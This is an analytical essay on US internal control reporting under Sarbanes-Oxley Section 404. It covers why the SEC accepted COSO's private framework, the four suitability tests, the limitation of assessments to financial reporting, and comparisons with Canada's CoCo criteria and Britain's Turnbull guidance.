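In 2014 the SEC brought a case against the chief executive and former finance chief of a Florida computer equipment company. It alleged that in 2008 and early 2009 both executives knew that the company's inventory controls were deficient and that people were circumventing them, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Charges CEO and CFO for Internal Control Reporting Violations*. The company relied on a credit line, and the amount it could borrow depended on its inventory and on what customers owed it. Posner (2014), a lawyer at Cooley, writes that the chief executive allegedly had the company record both too early so that it could borrow more.

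Both executives had certified that they had designed controls to provide reasonable assurance, which is what "effective" means, and that they had told the outside auditors about all significant deficiencies. The SEC charged that these certifications were false and that the executives had also misled the auditors in formal letters.

If the allegations are true, the executives who vouched for the controls were also circumventing them, and the auditors relied on those executives for information. An executive's signature is weak protection against that executive's own misconduct. The case is much weaker evidence against COSO's criteria. The inventory controls were already deficient and the executives knew it, so an honest assessment against the framework might well have found the controls ineffective. One case also cannot show how often executives override controls, or how often an auditor's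 own tests would catch them.

A chief executive's override of controls could reflect a limit that even an effective system has, or it could be a sign that the system was never effective. COSO's text supports both readings. In its 2012 draft, COSO wrote that even an organization with effective control may have a manager who is willing and able to override it. Yet Principle 1 requires a commitment to integrity, and a company whose chief executive falsifies its records seems to fail that principle. The PCAOB leans toward the second reading, because it counts any fraud by senior management, however small, as an indicator of a material weakness.

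### Candor or excuse

COSO presents the limits of internal control as a correction to people who see it as a cure-all. That is a fair reason to state them, because no set of human checks can rule out error or conspiracy, and investors may already expect too much. In 2023 the audit firm Grant Thornton told the PCAOB that its draft of *AS 1000* could widen the "expectations gap" between the assurance investors may think an audit provides and what it can provide. Audit firms have an interest in modest expectations, but their warning may still be right. Stating the limits also helps companies. The SEC argues that because the limits are well known, a company can design safeguards that reduce the risk, though not eliminate it.

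A less generous reading is that the limits make a verdict of "effective" very hard to refute. The PCAOB requires every auditor's report on controls to include a warning that, because of inherent limitations, controls may not prevent or detect misstatements. If the accounts later turn out to be false, management and the auditor can point to the warning and say that they never offered a guarantee. A misstatement also doesn't prove by itself that the controls were ineffective, since the severity of a deficiency depends on what could have gone wrong.

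A high failure rate would not discredit the verdicts either, because nobody has specified what probability counts as "remote". Suppose 3,000 companies receive the verdict "effective" in a year. About 30 of them could have controls that miss a material misstatement without discrediting the verdicts if "remote" means 1%, or 150 if it means 5%. Critics who call COSO's definition of effectiveness circular see a similar difficulty in the criteria.

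Still, some evidence counts against a finding that controls are effective. The PCAOB treats restating accounts to correct a material misstatement as an indicator of a material weakness. Auditors must also seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement from fraud, as the SEC stressed in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, so they cannot ignore management override just because it is an inherent limit of internal control.

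The limits of internal control can reasonably excuse a failure that a careful assessor could not have foreseen from the evidence available at the time. To judge whether a failure was foreseeable, a reviewer needs to know which controls the assessor relied on, the test results, and how the assessor dealt with the risk of override. The PCAOB requires auditors to document the evidence for their significant conclusions, but investors normally see only the published opinion, so they cannot tell bad luck from careless work.

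## Why the SEC accepted a private body's framework

Investors who see only the published opinion on a company's controls depend heavily on the criteria used to reach it. In its 2003 rule on Section 404, the SEC let companies use any framework that met certain conditions, rather than writing its own or requiring a particular one. It announced that COSO's framework already met those conditions.

### A proposal with no measure of effectiveness

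The SEC had tried twice before, in 1979 and 1988, to make managers report on controls. According to the SEC (2002), the 1979 version would have required managers to say whether their accounting controls gave reasonable assurance that, for example, transactions followed management's authorization. Neither attempt led to a final rule. Richard Steinberg, who led the Coopers & Lybrand team that wrote the COSO framework, explained why in the SEC Historical Society's *COSO at 30 Years* (2015). Companies objected to the cost and argued that no accepted standard of "effective" control existed to report against. Finance chiefs and auditors also worried about liability if they judged controls without such a standard.

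By October 2002 Congress had made internal control reports compulsory. The SEC proposed to define the controls using the definition in AU 319, a section of the auditing standards. AU 319 had taken that definition from COSO, but the SEC considered the AU 319 version more formal and more widely accessible.

As several commenters objected, AU 319 gave managers no measure of effectiveness. Its purpose was to help auditors understand a company's controls well enough to plan the audit of the accounts, which does not require them to decide whether the controls are good enough. Section 404 requires management, and then the auditor, to make that decision.

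Two committees of the American Bar Association (2002) recommended COSO's framework, asking the SEC either to adopt it or to accept it as one way of complying. The framework defined effectiveness and included tools for evaluating each component. Some banks had used it since 1993 under a banking law that already required managers to report on financial controls. The committees added that auditors' attestation standards already acknowledged COSO's criteria as suitable.

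The SEC had also asked whether it should set specific criteria for management's evaluation. Every commenter who answered said yes, but they disagreed about what the criteria should be. Some wanted the SEC to require COSO, or at least to acknowledge it. Others wanted the SEC to let managers use any suitable criteria from a group that followed due process.

The SEC's final rule requires management to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that has followed due process, including broad distribution of the framework for public comment. Management must also state whether the controls are effective. The SEC does not accept a statement that management has noticed nothing to suggest they are ineffective.

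### The four tests of suitability

The rule sets four tests for a suitable framework. The last column of the table gives invented examples of criteria that would fail.

| Test | What the SEC requires of the framework | A criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Free from bias | It must be free from bias. | "Count only the controls that management chooses to show." |
| Reasonably consistent in measurement | It must permit reasonably consistent qualitative and quantitative measurements of a company's internal control. | "Controls should be robust," with no explanation of "robust" |
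| Sufficiently complete | It must not omit relevant factors that would alter a conclusion about effectiveness. | A list that covers approvals and reconciliations but ignores who can alter the accounting software |
| Relevant | It must be relevant to evaluating internal control over financial reporting. | "Fewer than 1% of the factory's products are defective." |

The SEC took its tests for judging a framework from *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard that the PCAOB had inherited from the AICPA. The AICPA is also one of COSO's five sponsors, so the accounting profession supplied both the framework and the tests.

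The attestation standard calls for consistent measurements, "qualitative or quantitative", but the SEC changed "or" to "and" in its rule. Read literally, the rule requires a framework to produce numbers as well as judgments, and COSO's framework has no scores or weights. The SEC gave no sign that it meant to make the test stricter, and it cited the attestation standard as its source, so the change was probably loose paraphrase. Still, the wording left COSO's framework open to criticism. *COSO ― Is "it" fit for purpose?* compares it unfavorably with the Baldrige quality framework, which scores a company out of 1,000 points.

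The attestation standard also explains the consistency test, which the SEC left unexplained. Competent people who use the same criterion should ordinarily get "materially similar measurements", and an auditor should turn down an engagement if the criteria are too subjective or vague for that. The standard says that auditors will not always reach the same conclusion, because many evaluations require professional judgment, and that answers will vary more for "soft" information, such as a forecast, than for hard data.

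Under the attestation standard, an auditor should ordinarily consider criteria suitable if a group of experts has followed due process by exposing them for public comment. The auditor has to check criteria against the four tests when they come from somewhere else, such as the client or an industry association that did not follow due process. The SEC, by contrast, requires a framework both to have gone through due process and to pass the four tests.

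Public comment lets people point out that a criterion is vague or incomplete, but the body that wrote it may ignore them, or nobody may notice the problem until assessors start using the text.

### Why the SEC did not make COSO compulsory

The SEC wrote that COSO's framework "satisfies our criteria and may be used". It said it did not require the framework because suitable ones already existed in Canada and Britain, and someone might develop another in the United States. The attestation standard likewise allows more than one set of suitable criteria for the same subject. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolves every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, and another by how many customers buy again within three months.

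This freedom to choose a framework made little difference at first. In *COSO*, a legal column written soon after the rule, Ferrara found it hard to imagine that any American public company would choose another framework for its first report. Companies knew the SEC would accept the COSO framework, but they would have had to defend a new one to their auditors, and perhaps later in court.

Ferrara also complained that the SEC had exceeded its mandate, because Congress had asked only for an assessment of controls and had not mentioned a framework. This objection seems weak, since nobody can assess effectiveness without some standard. Ferrara more fairly called the guidance on suitability "thin," because the SEC stated all four tests in a single sentence and did not explain how to apply them.

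### The case for using private criteria

The SEC had little time to write its own framework. Its original proposal would have applied to financial years ending on or after September 15, 2003, and the final rule gave larger companies only nine more months. COSO had expected to write its framework in about a year, but it took three. If the SEC had started writing its own in 2003, companies would probably have had to begin reporting without a framework, or Congress's requirement would have had to be delayed.

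COSO had already consulted many of the people the SEC would have needed to ask. According to Steinberg, more than a thousand people, including chief executives, directors, legislators and regulators, contributed through interviews, questionnaires, workshops and field tests. The project's advisory council included executives from IBM, AT&T and Shell Oil. Steinberg has an obvious interest in describing the work as thorough, but COSO removed several components after public comment, which suggests that the consultation had some effect.

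A common framework also makes reports easier to compare. The American Bar Association committees noted that about 60% of Fortune 500 companies already published a report on their controls, but that the contents varied widely. If each company had written its own criteria, an investor could have learned little from comparing two reports that both called controls "effective". Many auditors also knew COSO's framework already. Larry Rittenberg, COSO's chair in the mid-2000s, told the SEC Historical Society that the major auditing textbooks had incorporated it in the 1990s, so new auditors were familiar with it when they started work.

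Finally, a private body can revise its criteria without waiting for a government rule, and companies can switch to a rival framework if it doesn't. The drawback is that in 2013 COSO could replace the framework that nearly every listed company used for a legally required report, and COSO itself set the date on which the old version would lapse.

Steinberg went further and suggested that Congress might never have included Section 404 without the framework, while admitting that nobody can know. The two failed proposals make this plausible. But Congress acted after Enron and WorldCom had collapsed, and it might have required the reports anyway and left the SEC to find the criteria.

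### A finding without a demonstration

None of these advantages shows that COSO passed the four tests. The SEC asserted that it did in its discussion of frameworks, without addressing each test or citing any trial in which different assessors applied the framework to the same company. *COSO ― Is “it” fit for purpose?* calls this claim a "massive untested assumption" and blames it for much of the confusion and cost of the first years of Section 404. The paper applies the four tests and finds the framework deficient on each, although on relevance it objects only that COSO is not the best available.

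The SEC had some grounds for its conclusion. COSO had followed the kind of process that ordinarily makes criteria suitable under the attestation standard, and the bar association's committees had told the SEC so. Banks had also used the framework for about ten years. The committees called that use successful, but nobody had published figures on how consistently the banks and their auditors reached their conclusions, and the SEC cited none. Its finding therefore rested mainly on COSO's reputation and process, which are poor substitutes for a trial in judging whether the framework met the consistency test.

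The SEC later conceded part of the critics' case. In July 2006 it said that COSO "does not set forth detailed guidance", a statement the Institute of Management Accountants quoted in its slides for the SEC, *Sarbanes Oxley Section 404*. The slides also quoted Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, who had said in May that auditors had guidance on judging controls but managers had none, so companies were using the auditors' standard instead. The SEC issued its own guidance for managers in 2007.

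This does not amount to an admission that COSO had failed the tests. The 2003 rule deliberately left the method of evaluation open because the SEC thought it should vary from company to company. A framework can also set a sound standard without explaining how to gather the evidence. But many managers had evidently found the framework insufficient on its own.

### The dispute over "free from bias"

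The objection on bias concerns who wrote the framework. COSO's sponsors include associations of academics, finance executives and management accountants, but Steinberg said that the Coopers & Lybrand team "really made the final decisions" on the framework's content. COSO's board could then accept or reject the final report. Steinberg added that the firm invested heavily in the work because it saw itself as a leader in the profession and thought the text might become a standard.

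COSO continued to work this way. In 2006 it invited firms to bid for a project on monitoring and warned them that it typically paid only their out-of-pocket expenses. The winner gained a public association with COSO. This favors large firms that can afford to work for influence. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which wrote the 2013 revision, also helped COSO produce guidance for boards in 2026, as reported in The IIA's *COSO releases new board oversight guidance developed with PwC*.

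*COSO ― Is “it” fit for purpose?* argues that all this gave COSO's work an "audit bias". It points out that quality managers, risk specialists and computer specialists each have their own frameworks and rarely use the term "internal control", which auditors invented. Paul Sharman, then president of the IMA, made a cruder argument in Accounting Today's *IMA pursues alternative to COSO guidance on SOX 404*. He said auditors liked strict control audits because they brought in work and fees, and that letting auditors decide whether controls were satisfactory was like putting a monkey in charge of the peanuts.

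These are reasons to read the framework with suspicion, but the SEC's test applies to the criteria themselves. To show that they are biased, a critic would need to identify a component or principle that would lead an honest assessor to the wrong conclusion, and neither Sharman nor the hostile history identifies one. It is also unclear whether auditors would benefit more from demanding criteria, which bring in more fees, or vague ones, which make it harder to blame them afterward.

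Giving the work to managers would not have removed the risk of bias, because they would have been writing the criteria for judging their own controls. Even the hostile history describes completely unbiased work as an elusive goal. A more practical safeguard is to let people with different interests challenge a draft and see how the drafters respond. That safeguard depends heavily on how well COSO's comment process works.

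### COSO's organization, comment process and terms of access

For its first two decades, COSO had little formal organization. Rittenberg (2005), writing to an SEC advisory committee as COSO's chair, called it a "virtual organization". According to the hostile history, written about a year later, COSO had no legal existence, no governance structure, no funding beyond its sponsors' contributions and no regulator overseeing it. It also had no routine for revising the framework, which stayed essentially unchanged for 21 years. None of this broke the SEC's rule, which covers how a body develops its framework but does not require the body to keep it up to date.

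Rittenberg said COSO would post its draft guidance for smaller companies on its website, send copies to regulators, allow 60 days for comments and publicly explain how it had dealt with the major ones. It planned no public hearings but would reconsider if the comments showed a need for them. The SEC had made every comment letter on its Section 404 proposal public, but COSO would let commenters choose whether to have theirs published. Readers might therefore be unable to check whether COSO's explanation had left out an awkward objection.

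Comments can nevertheless stop a COSO project. In 2025 COSO published a draft corporate governance framework and then withdrew it. Compliance Week's *All Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission articles* attributes the withdrawal to "extensive feedback" and provisions in a new federal law.

COSO now has somewhat more structure. The same five bodies still sponsor and fund it, according to COSO's withdrawn draft *Corporate Governance Framework*. Lucia Wind became its first full-time chair and executive director in December 2023, as announced in the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) *COSO Names Chair Lucia Wind as its first Executive Director* (2024). Wind's term ends on December 31, 2026, and a successor is due to start a three-year term the next day. The IIA, one of the sponsors, is running the selection, according to The Accountant's *COSO begins search for next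 board chair*.

In 2015 Rittenberg suggested that COSO consider admitting other members, such as the National Association of Corporate Directors, because people saw its five sponsors mainly as accounting organizations. COSO has not done so. Its leadership is more professional than in 2005, but the SEC still has no formal say in who runs it or what it publishes.

Another complaint is that COSO gives away only a summary of the framework and sells the full text under copyright. The attestation standard requires criteria to be available to the people who use the auditor's report. If only certain parties can obtain the criteria, the auditor must restrict the report to those parties. The SEC also praised the use of "publicly available" measures. Anyone can buy the framework, so it probably meets the requirement, but few small investors will pay for a technical manual to find out what "effective"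 means. In 2002 the SEC preferred AU 319 partly because it was more accessible, but it endorsed COSO the next year without discussing accessibility again.

COSO also controls which edition people can get. FM magazine's *Eagerly anticipated COSO framework set for May release* reported that COSO would stop making the 1992 text available once the new edition superseded it. Companies had relied on the 1992 text for about a decade of Section 404 reports, and anyone who wants to check a conclusion in those reports now has to find an old copy.

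### The rival framework that the IMA did not launch

The SEC had left room for other frameworks, and in 2005 one of COSO's own sponsors, the IMA, tried to supply one. It announced a conference for that December to preview a framework for managers that it had developed with Paisley Consulting. Many people withdrew when they learned that a COSO sponsor was offering an alternative to COSO. According to one unnamed person close to the matter, regulators refused to attend because they did not want to appear to endorse a rival. The IMA cancelled the conference.

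Rittenberg said that, as COSO's chair, he had advised the IMA to delay the launch until they could talk. He also said that improvements should come from within COSO. In late January 2006, the IMA agreed to develop its system within the COSO framework.

The IMA continued to criticize COSO. Sharman told Accounting Today that COSO's forthcoming guidance for smaller companies was a checklist written by auditors for auditors, and that management accountants were better qualified to write guidance on control. The IMA's version would focus on real and plausible risks in each accounting process. The IMA planned to publish drafts for comment and hoped the SEC would accept the result, so it clearly had the 2003 rule in mind. Jeffrey Thomson, an IMA vice president who also sat on COSO's board, said the aim was not to "slam COSO" but to improve a product that had not been renewed in 15 years.

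In July 2006 the SEC asked for views on guidance for managers. The IMA (2006) replied in September with a paper on assessing financial controls instead of answers to the SEC's 35 questions. In February 2007, IMA representatives met SEC and PCAOB staff to discuss the two bodies' proposed guidance. The SEC's *Memorandum to the File* (2007) lists Tim Leech of Paisley Consulting among the IMA representatives.

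By then the IMA had said publicly that COSO never intended its 1992 framework to meet the SEC's four tests, and that the framework did not fully meet them. The first claim is only partly right. COSO could not have designed the framework around a rule that did not yet exist, but Steinberg recalled that the authors had in mind the need for a basis for reporting if the SEC or Congress ever required it.

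The cancelled conference is weak evidence that regulators protected COSO from competition. The claim that they refused the new framework comes from one anonymous source, and the framework was at too early a stage for the SEC to have a finished text to accept or reject. But the episode does point to a difficulty in the rule, which requires a framework to be "recognized" as well as suitable. The SEC did not explain how a new framework could gain recognition. Companies have little reason to adopt one before regulators and auditors accept it, and a framework that nobody uses gives regulators little reason to consider it. The IMA stayed in COSO, and CPA Practice Advisor's *COSO Begins Search for New Board Chair* still listed it as a sponsor in 2026.

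## How the framework was narrowed to financial reporting

COSO wrote its framework for operations, reporting and compliance, but under the SEC's 2003 rule, management and the auditor evaluate only internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). This limits what an investor can learn from a conclusion that controls are "effective", but it also gives assessors a much clearer idea of what the controls are supposed to achieve.

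### The legal definition of ICFR

The SEC kept the core of COSO's definition of internal control but narrowed the objective. The process must give reasonable assurance that financial reporting is reliable and that the published financial statements follow generally accepted accounting principles. The SEC added that the chief executive and the finance chief must design the process or supervise its design. The process includes policies and procedures that:

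- keep records that accurately reflect, in reasonable detail, the company's transactions and what it does with its assets
- give reasonable assurance that the company records transactions as accounting rules require, and that it receives and spends money only as managers and directors have authorized
- give reasonable assurance that the company will prevent, or detect in time, any unauthorized acquisition, use or disposal of assets that could have a material effect on the financial statements

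The first two items come from Section 103 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which lists what the auditor must evaluate. The third, on safeguarding assets, comes from an addendum that COSO published in 1994.

The SEC left out COSO's operations objectives and most of its compliance objectives. It kept only compliance with laws directly related to preparing financial statements, such as the SEC's own reporting requirements. Auditors of financial statements already made a similar distinction. The AICPA's *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit* (1995) gives income tax law as an example of a law that may matter to an audit, because a company applies it to calculate its tax charge. Controls over health and safety compliance, or over how managers set prices, ordinarily do not matter to an audit.

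### Why the SEC refused a wider definition

A few commenters urged the SEC to include controls over corporate governance and over the management of all the company's risks. The SEC agreed that these were important but gave three reasons for leaving them out.

The most important reason for the narrowing was the wording of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404 refers to the "internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting", while Section 302, on executives' certifications, refers simply to "internal controls". This difference supports the SEC's reading that Section 404 covers only controls over financial reporting.

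The second reason was cost. Many commenters said that even the narrow definition would be a substantial burden, and they were right. According to CFO magazine, the SEC first projected that each company would spend less than $100,000 on its internal control reports, but later surveys put the average at about 20 times that amount. A rule that also covered factory safety and legal compliance would have cost even more.

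Finally, the SEC noted that independent accountants had not traditionally tested or attested to controls outside financial reporting. This appeal to custom is weak, because Section 404 gave most auditors a new duty. An argument about skill would have been stronger, since an accountant who can trace an invoice may not be able to tell whether a pressure valve is safe.

Companies found it hard to separate the financial part of the framework from the rest. Paul Peters, who directed the Sarbanes-Oxley project at the chemicals company Celanese, told CFO magazine that selecting the areas related to financial reporting was difficult, and called COSO a "white elephant" that went beyond what the law required. The chipmaker Ramtron listed paying appropriate prices for supplies among its Sarbanes-Oxley objectives. That looks more like an operations objective, because a company that overpays and records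 the payment correctly still has accurate accounts. The payment would concern ICFR if, for example, it exceeded what managers had authorized.

### The fence around the inventory

The boundary is especially hard to draw for controls that protect assets, because a theft costs the company money and may also make its accounts wrong. The SEC illustrated this with COSO's example of a fence around inventory and a gatekeeper who checks that anyone moving goods has permission.

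Suppose a company's records show $50 million of stock, but thieves have got past its fence and taken $4 million. If employees count the stock before the company prepares its accounts, they will find only $46 million, and the company will record the loss. The fence failed as an operations control, and the shareholders are $4 million poorer. But the accounts are correct, so the failure did not affect financial reporting.

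Now suppose the company never counts its stock and relies solely on perpetual inventory records, a running tally that it updates with each delivery and shipment. The tally doesn't include thefts, so the accounts still show $50 million and overstate both assets and profit by $4 million. Here the fence is also a reporting control, because the tally is reliable only if goods cannot leave without a record.

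The category therefore depends on the company's other controls and may change during the year. For example, if a company counts its stock every December but uses perpetual records for its quarterly accounts, the fence would matter to the quarterly figures but normally not to the annual ones.

Auditors treat other assets the same way. The AICPA gives the example of a lockbox system, in which customers' payments go straight to a bank so that employees do not handle the cash. Such a system may be relevant to a financial audit, while controls that stop a factory from using too much material generally are not, because the accounts can record the cost of the waste correctly.

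### The 1994 addendum

Auditing standards once treated safeguarding assets as a primary objective of accounting control. In 1988 the AICPA's standard-setting board reduced it to one part of a company's control procedures. COSO followed in 1992 by classifying safeguarding mainly as an operations objective, and the General Accounting Office objected. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act requires companies to restrict access to their assets, so a management report that ignored such controls would not have fully covered the law's requirements.

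COSO responded in May 1994 with an addendum to *Reporting to External Parties* (1994), one of the framework's volumes. COSO maintained that its definition of internal control was still appropriate, but conceded that readers could reasonably expect a report on financial controls to cover the unauthorized acquisition, use or disposal of assets. It therefore added a separate definition of internal control over safeguarding assets, limited to losses that could materially affect the financial statements.

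The SEC copied this definition almost word for word into its own definition of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) because, it said, people could otherwise have disagreed about whether ICFR included safeguarding. The companies that would have to publish these reports were also subject to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act.

The addition had a limited effect, because a company can make up for failing to prevent a loss by detecting it in time. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which the board replaced in 2007, gives the example of a company that uses inventory tags to prevent losses and also counts its stock in time for each quarterly and annual report. If the tags fail but the count prevents a misstatement, the failure is neither a material weakness nor a "significant deficiency", the next grade down. The company could therefore lose stock to theft every quarter and still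 have effective ICFR, as long as it records the losses correctly and discloses them adequately. COSO reasoned in the addendum that readers of accurate accounts learn of the loss and can then consider whether to act.

During the 2013 revision, some respondents wanted safeguarding of assets to be a separate category of objective, and others wanted it included in all three existing categories. COSO kept it primarily under operations but accepted that it could also relate to reporting and compliance.

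### What a financial objective supplies

Accounting rules and securities law leave management little choice of objectives in financial reporting. In its 2013 guidance on external financial reporting, COSO suggests the objective of preparing reliable statements in accordance with generally accepted accounting principles. Those principles specify in detail what the company has to get right.

Management can divide this objective into "assertions", which are claims about each item in the accounts. The table shows one common set applied to inventory.

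| Assertion | Question about the inventory |
|---|---|
| Existence | Is the stock actually in the warehouse? |
| Completeness | Do the accounts include all of the company's stock? |
| Rights and obligations | Does the company own the stock, or is it holding some for a supplier? |
| Valuation | Is the recorded amount right for goods that are damaged or out of date? |
| Presentation and disclosure | Do the accounts describe and classify the stock properly? |

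For each question, an assessor can look for the control that would catch a wrong answer. For instance, a stock count helps confirm that the goods exist but doesn't show who owns them.

Materiality sets a threshold for error. If investors would care about an error only if it reached $3 million, and the weaknesses in a company's inventory controls could let through errors of at most $200,000, the assessor has a good reason to tolerate those weaknesses. The threshold also limits management, which COSO says should accept a reporting risk only if it could not lead to a material error, alone or together with other risks. In its operations, by contrast, a company may knowingly take a large risk for a large profit.

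Effective control over factory safety is much harder to define. No factory can guarantee that nobody will be hurt, so someone has to decide how many injuries are acceptable and how to weigh a broken finger against a death. Management could set the limit and an auditor could test the controls against it, but a dangerous factory might then pass because management had set the limit too high.

Compliance falls between financial reporting and operations. The law sets the rule but often doesn't define how serious a violation must be to matter, as materiality does for accounting errors. If inspectors find one of a company's 400 fire exits blocked, it is unclear whether its compliance controls are ineffective. Some goals outside finance are precise, such as a legal limit on a pollutant, so the difference from accounting is one of degree.

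Accounting is not exact either, and COSO acknowledges that management has to use judgment when it makes estimates and applies accounting rules to complex transactions. With a financial objective, though, an assessor knows what kind of failure to look for and has some idea of how large a failure has to be before it matters. The objective doesn't establish how much integrity or board oversight is enough.

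### What an investor cannot learn from the opinion

The drawback of this clarity is that investors cannot tell from a clean opinion on ICFR whether a company is safe, lawful or well run. A company can receive one despite having dangerous storage tanks and an unworkable business plan. COSO classes underpricing a product, or giving credit to customers who are unlikely to pay, as operations matters. The PCAOB also excluded business continuity planning from ICFR, reasoning that it does not affect a company's current ability to record and report its transactions. A company with no plan for a fire at its data center could therefore receive a clean opinion.

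Unlawful conduct sometimes affects the accounts. A company that records a bribe as a consulting fee has a false record, and one that faces a large fine may have to report it. But the accounts usually reflect the harm from such conduct only afterward, and only if the sum is large enough. A $2 million penalty for a fatal accident may be immaterial to a company that earns $5 billion a year.

The GAO had complained in 1992 that COSO failed to encourage evaluation of controls over compliance with laws and regulations, and the SEC's definition left most of that gap open. The SEC's choice was still reasonable for a law about financial reporting, because if it had required an assessment of all three categories, managers and auditors would have had to invent thresholds for much of what they assessed. But under Section 404, COSO's criteria have long been used in combination with accounting rules and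 materiality, so that record is much weaker evidence that the criteria would work where nobody outside the company has defined the goal or what counts as a serious failure.

### Reporting without the word "financial"

COSO removed "financial" from the name of its reporting category in 2013 partly because companies were already publishing reports on sustainability and social responsibility, according to two former COSO chairs in the preface to COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Sustainability Reporting (ICSR)* (2023). This could not widen Section 404, because the SEC's definition still covered only financial reporting. But it gave companies a basis for applying the framework to other reports, and the 2023 guidance applies all seventeen principles to figures such as greenhouse gas emissions and the percentage of women on a board.

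COSO calls the guidance "nonauthoritative", meaning it gives only the interpretation of its six authors. They acknowledge that control over sustainability reporting "is not well established in practice". Companies often keep their sustainability data in spreadsheets with few formal controls, and much of it involves estimates or comes from outside the company.

A sustainability report may also contain dozens or even hundreds of measures. One proposal is for a company to concentrate its controls on the few that are most useful for decisions. This is a sensible way to limit the cost, but it lets management choose which measures to focus on, a choice that accounting rules largely remove in financial reporting. For example, a company cannot leave its debts out of a financial control assessment on the grounds that other figures are more useful.

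The threshold for error is also looser for non-financial reports. Under Principle 8, on fraud, COSO describes fraudulent financial reporting as deception that may produce a *material* omission or misstatement. For non-financial reports, including those on health and safety, it refers instead to "reporting with less than the intended level of precision". Management can set that level if no outside body has.

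Outside standards help assessors check some measures. Companies typically calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, for example, so an assessor can check the figures against a common method. But a company can have good control over a report without controlling the activity it describes. If it counts and publishes every workplace injury accurately, it meets its reporting objective even if injuries double, just as a company can correctly report the theft of its stock. To judge whether the company protects its workers, an assessor would have to apply the framework to an operations or compliance objective, and someone would first have to decide what number of injuries is acceptable.

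## Canada's CoCo, Britain's Turnbull guidance and COSO's dominance

Accountants in Canada and Britain also wrote control frameworks in the 1990s that, like COSO's, covered operations and compliance as well as financial reporting. The SEC named both in a footnote to its 2003 rule as suitable alternatives to COSO's. Few companies that report in the United States have used either.

### Canada's criteria of control

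The Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants published its twenty criteria of control, usually called CoCo, in 1995. The IMA reproduced them all in its 2006 paper for the SEC. The table summarizes them.

| Group | What the criteria call for |
|---|---|
| Purpose (5) | Clear objectives; assessment of significant risks; policies that tell people what is expected of them and how free they are to act; plans; measurable targets |
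| Commitment (4) | Shared ethical values; personnel policies that fit those values; clear authority and accountability; mutual trust |
| Capability (5) | People with the right knowledge, skills and tools; communication that supports the objectives; timely information; coordinated decisions; control activities built into the organization |
| Monitoring and learning (6) | Watching for changes that call for new objectives or controls; comparing performance with targets; challenging assumptions; reassessing information needs; following up on problems; periodic assessment of control by management |

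COSO's 1992 text treated objectives as a precondition of control. CoCo makes setting them its first criterion, so an assessor can fault a company's control if its objectives are unclear or lack measurable targets. Under CoCo, a company should also keep questioning those objectives. For example, a lender might plan to double its business on the assumption that borrowers will keep repaying as they did during a boom. A risk assessment under COSO might identify the danger, but CoCo has a separate criterion for challenging such assumptions.

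The IMA considered CoCo "quite different" from COSO's framework because it concentrates more on people. The clearest example is the criterion on mutual trust. CoCo includes it because people share information more readily when they trust each other, which is sensible, but an assessor would struggle to test it. A staff survey might show that 70% of employees trust their managers, but CoCo doesn't define how much trust is sufficient. According to the IMA, the Canadian institute also wanted criteria clear enough that users would not interpret them in significantly different ways, which is hard to achieve with a criterion on mutual trust.

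### The Turnbull guidance

Britain's Turnbull guidance is for the directors of listed companies. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) published it in 1999, and it is named after Nigel Turnbull, who chaired the working party that wrote it. The original was only 14 pages long, according to Compliance Week. The Financial Reporting Council (2005), which is responsible for Britain's corporate governance code, lightly revised it in *Internal Control*.

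Much of it would be familiar to anyone who has used COSO's framework. A system of control includes a control environment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring, and it provides reasonable but not absolute assurance. But Turnbull relies on the board's own review, which works as follows:

1. The board decides which risks are acceptable, and weighs the cost of controls against their benefit.
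2. Management designs and operates controls that fit the board's policy. During the year it reports to the board on significant risks and on any significant failings.
3. Once a year the board makes its own assessment of all material controls, including operational and compliance controls. It considers how the risks have changed, how good management's monitoring is, and how often controls have failed.
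4. In the annual report, the board accepts responsibility for the system and summarizes how it reviewed effectiveness. It also confirms that it has taken, or is taking, the necessary action on significant failings. If it cannot make these disclosures, it has to say so and explain why.

The board must form a view on effectiveness in the third step, but it does not have to publish that view in the fourth. Shareholders learn that the directors have reviewed the controls and are dealing with what they found.

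The auditor's role is also small. As ICAEW (2006) explained to the SEC that April, auditors review whether the company has documents to support the board's statement and whether the statement reflects what the board did, but they do not audit the controls.

### One weakness in two annual reports

A British company that also sold shares in the United States could use Turnbull for its Section 404 assessment, but it still had to publish a conclusion on whether its controls were effective. Suppose a manufacturer listed in London and New York discovers in November that nobody reviews the conversion of its foreign sales into pounds, so a material error could go undetected. It hires a reviewer who will start in February, after its financial year ends on December 31.

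In its British report, the board can describe its review and confirm that it is taking the necessary action. In its American report, management has to name Turnbull as its framework and assess the company's financial controls as they stood on December 31. The material weakness still existed on that date, so management must conclude that the controls were not effective. A company without such a weakness would use much the same words as the sample report in the Journal of Accountancy, which calls the controls "effective based on those criteria," but would name Turnbull instead of COSO as the framework.

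The Financial Reporting Council published a guide to using Turnbull in this way in December 2004. The Council warned, in a passage the IMA quoted, that nothing in Turnbull reduced a company's obligations under American law. Turnbull could help a company organize its assessment, but the American rule on material weaknesses set the standard its controls had to meet.

The CFO's *Work to do with Turnbull 2* pointed out a further risk for companies that reported in both countries. If directors told British shareholders that they were dealing with significant failings, the SEC might infer that the company had material weaknesses it had not properly disclosed. That inference could be wrong, because a significant failing under Turnbull could concern factory safety and have no effect on the accounts.

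### The case against a public verdict

The Financial Reporting Council's review group asked in 2004 whether Britain should adopt something like Section 404. Almost all the companies that responded said no, and so did most of the investors, according to ICAEW. Their main reason was that the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit, but they also objected to the verdict itself:

- Outside financial reporting, how a company responds to a risk depends on how much risk it is willing to take, so no objective standard of "effective" exists.
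- Readers could easily take "effective" to mean that nothing could go wrong.
- Companies might concentrate on compliance and neglect the actual management of risk.

The objection about standards is sound for operations but much weaker for financial reporting, where accounting rules and materiality supply most of the standard.

ICAEW also argued that Turnbull had worked because it prescribed so little, which meant that boards had to think about control themselves and could not delegate the job to a project team. In a survey for the review, some 70% of listed companies worth less than £500 million considered the benefits at least equal to the costs. This shows that smaller companies found Turnbull acceptable, but not that their accounts became more reliable. ICAEW had also published the guidance it was praising.

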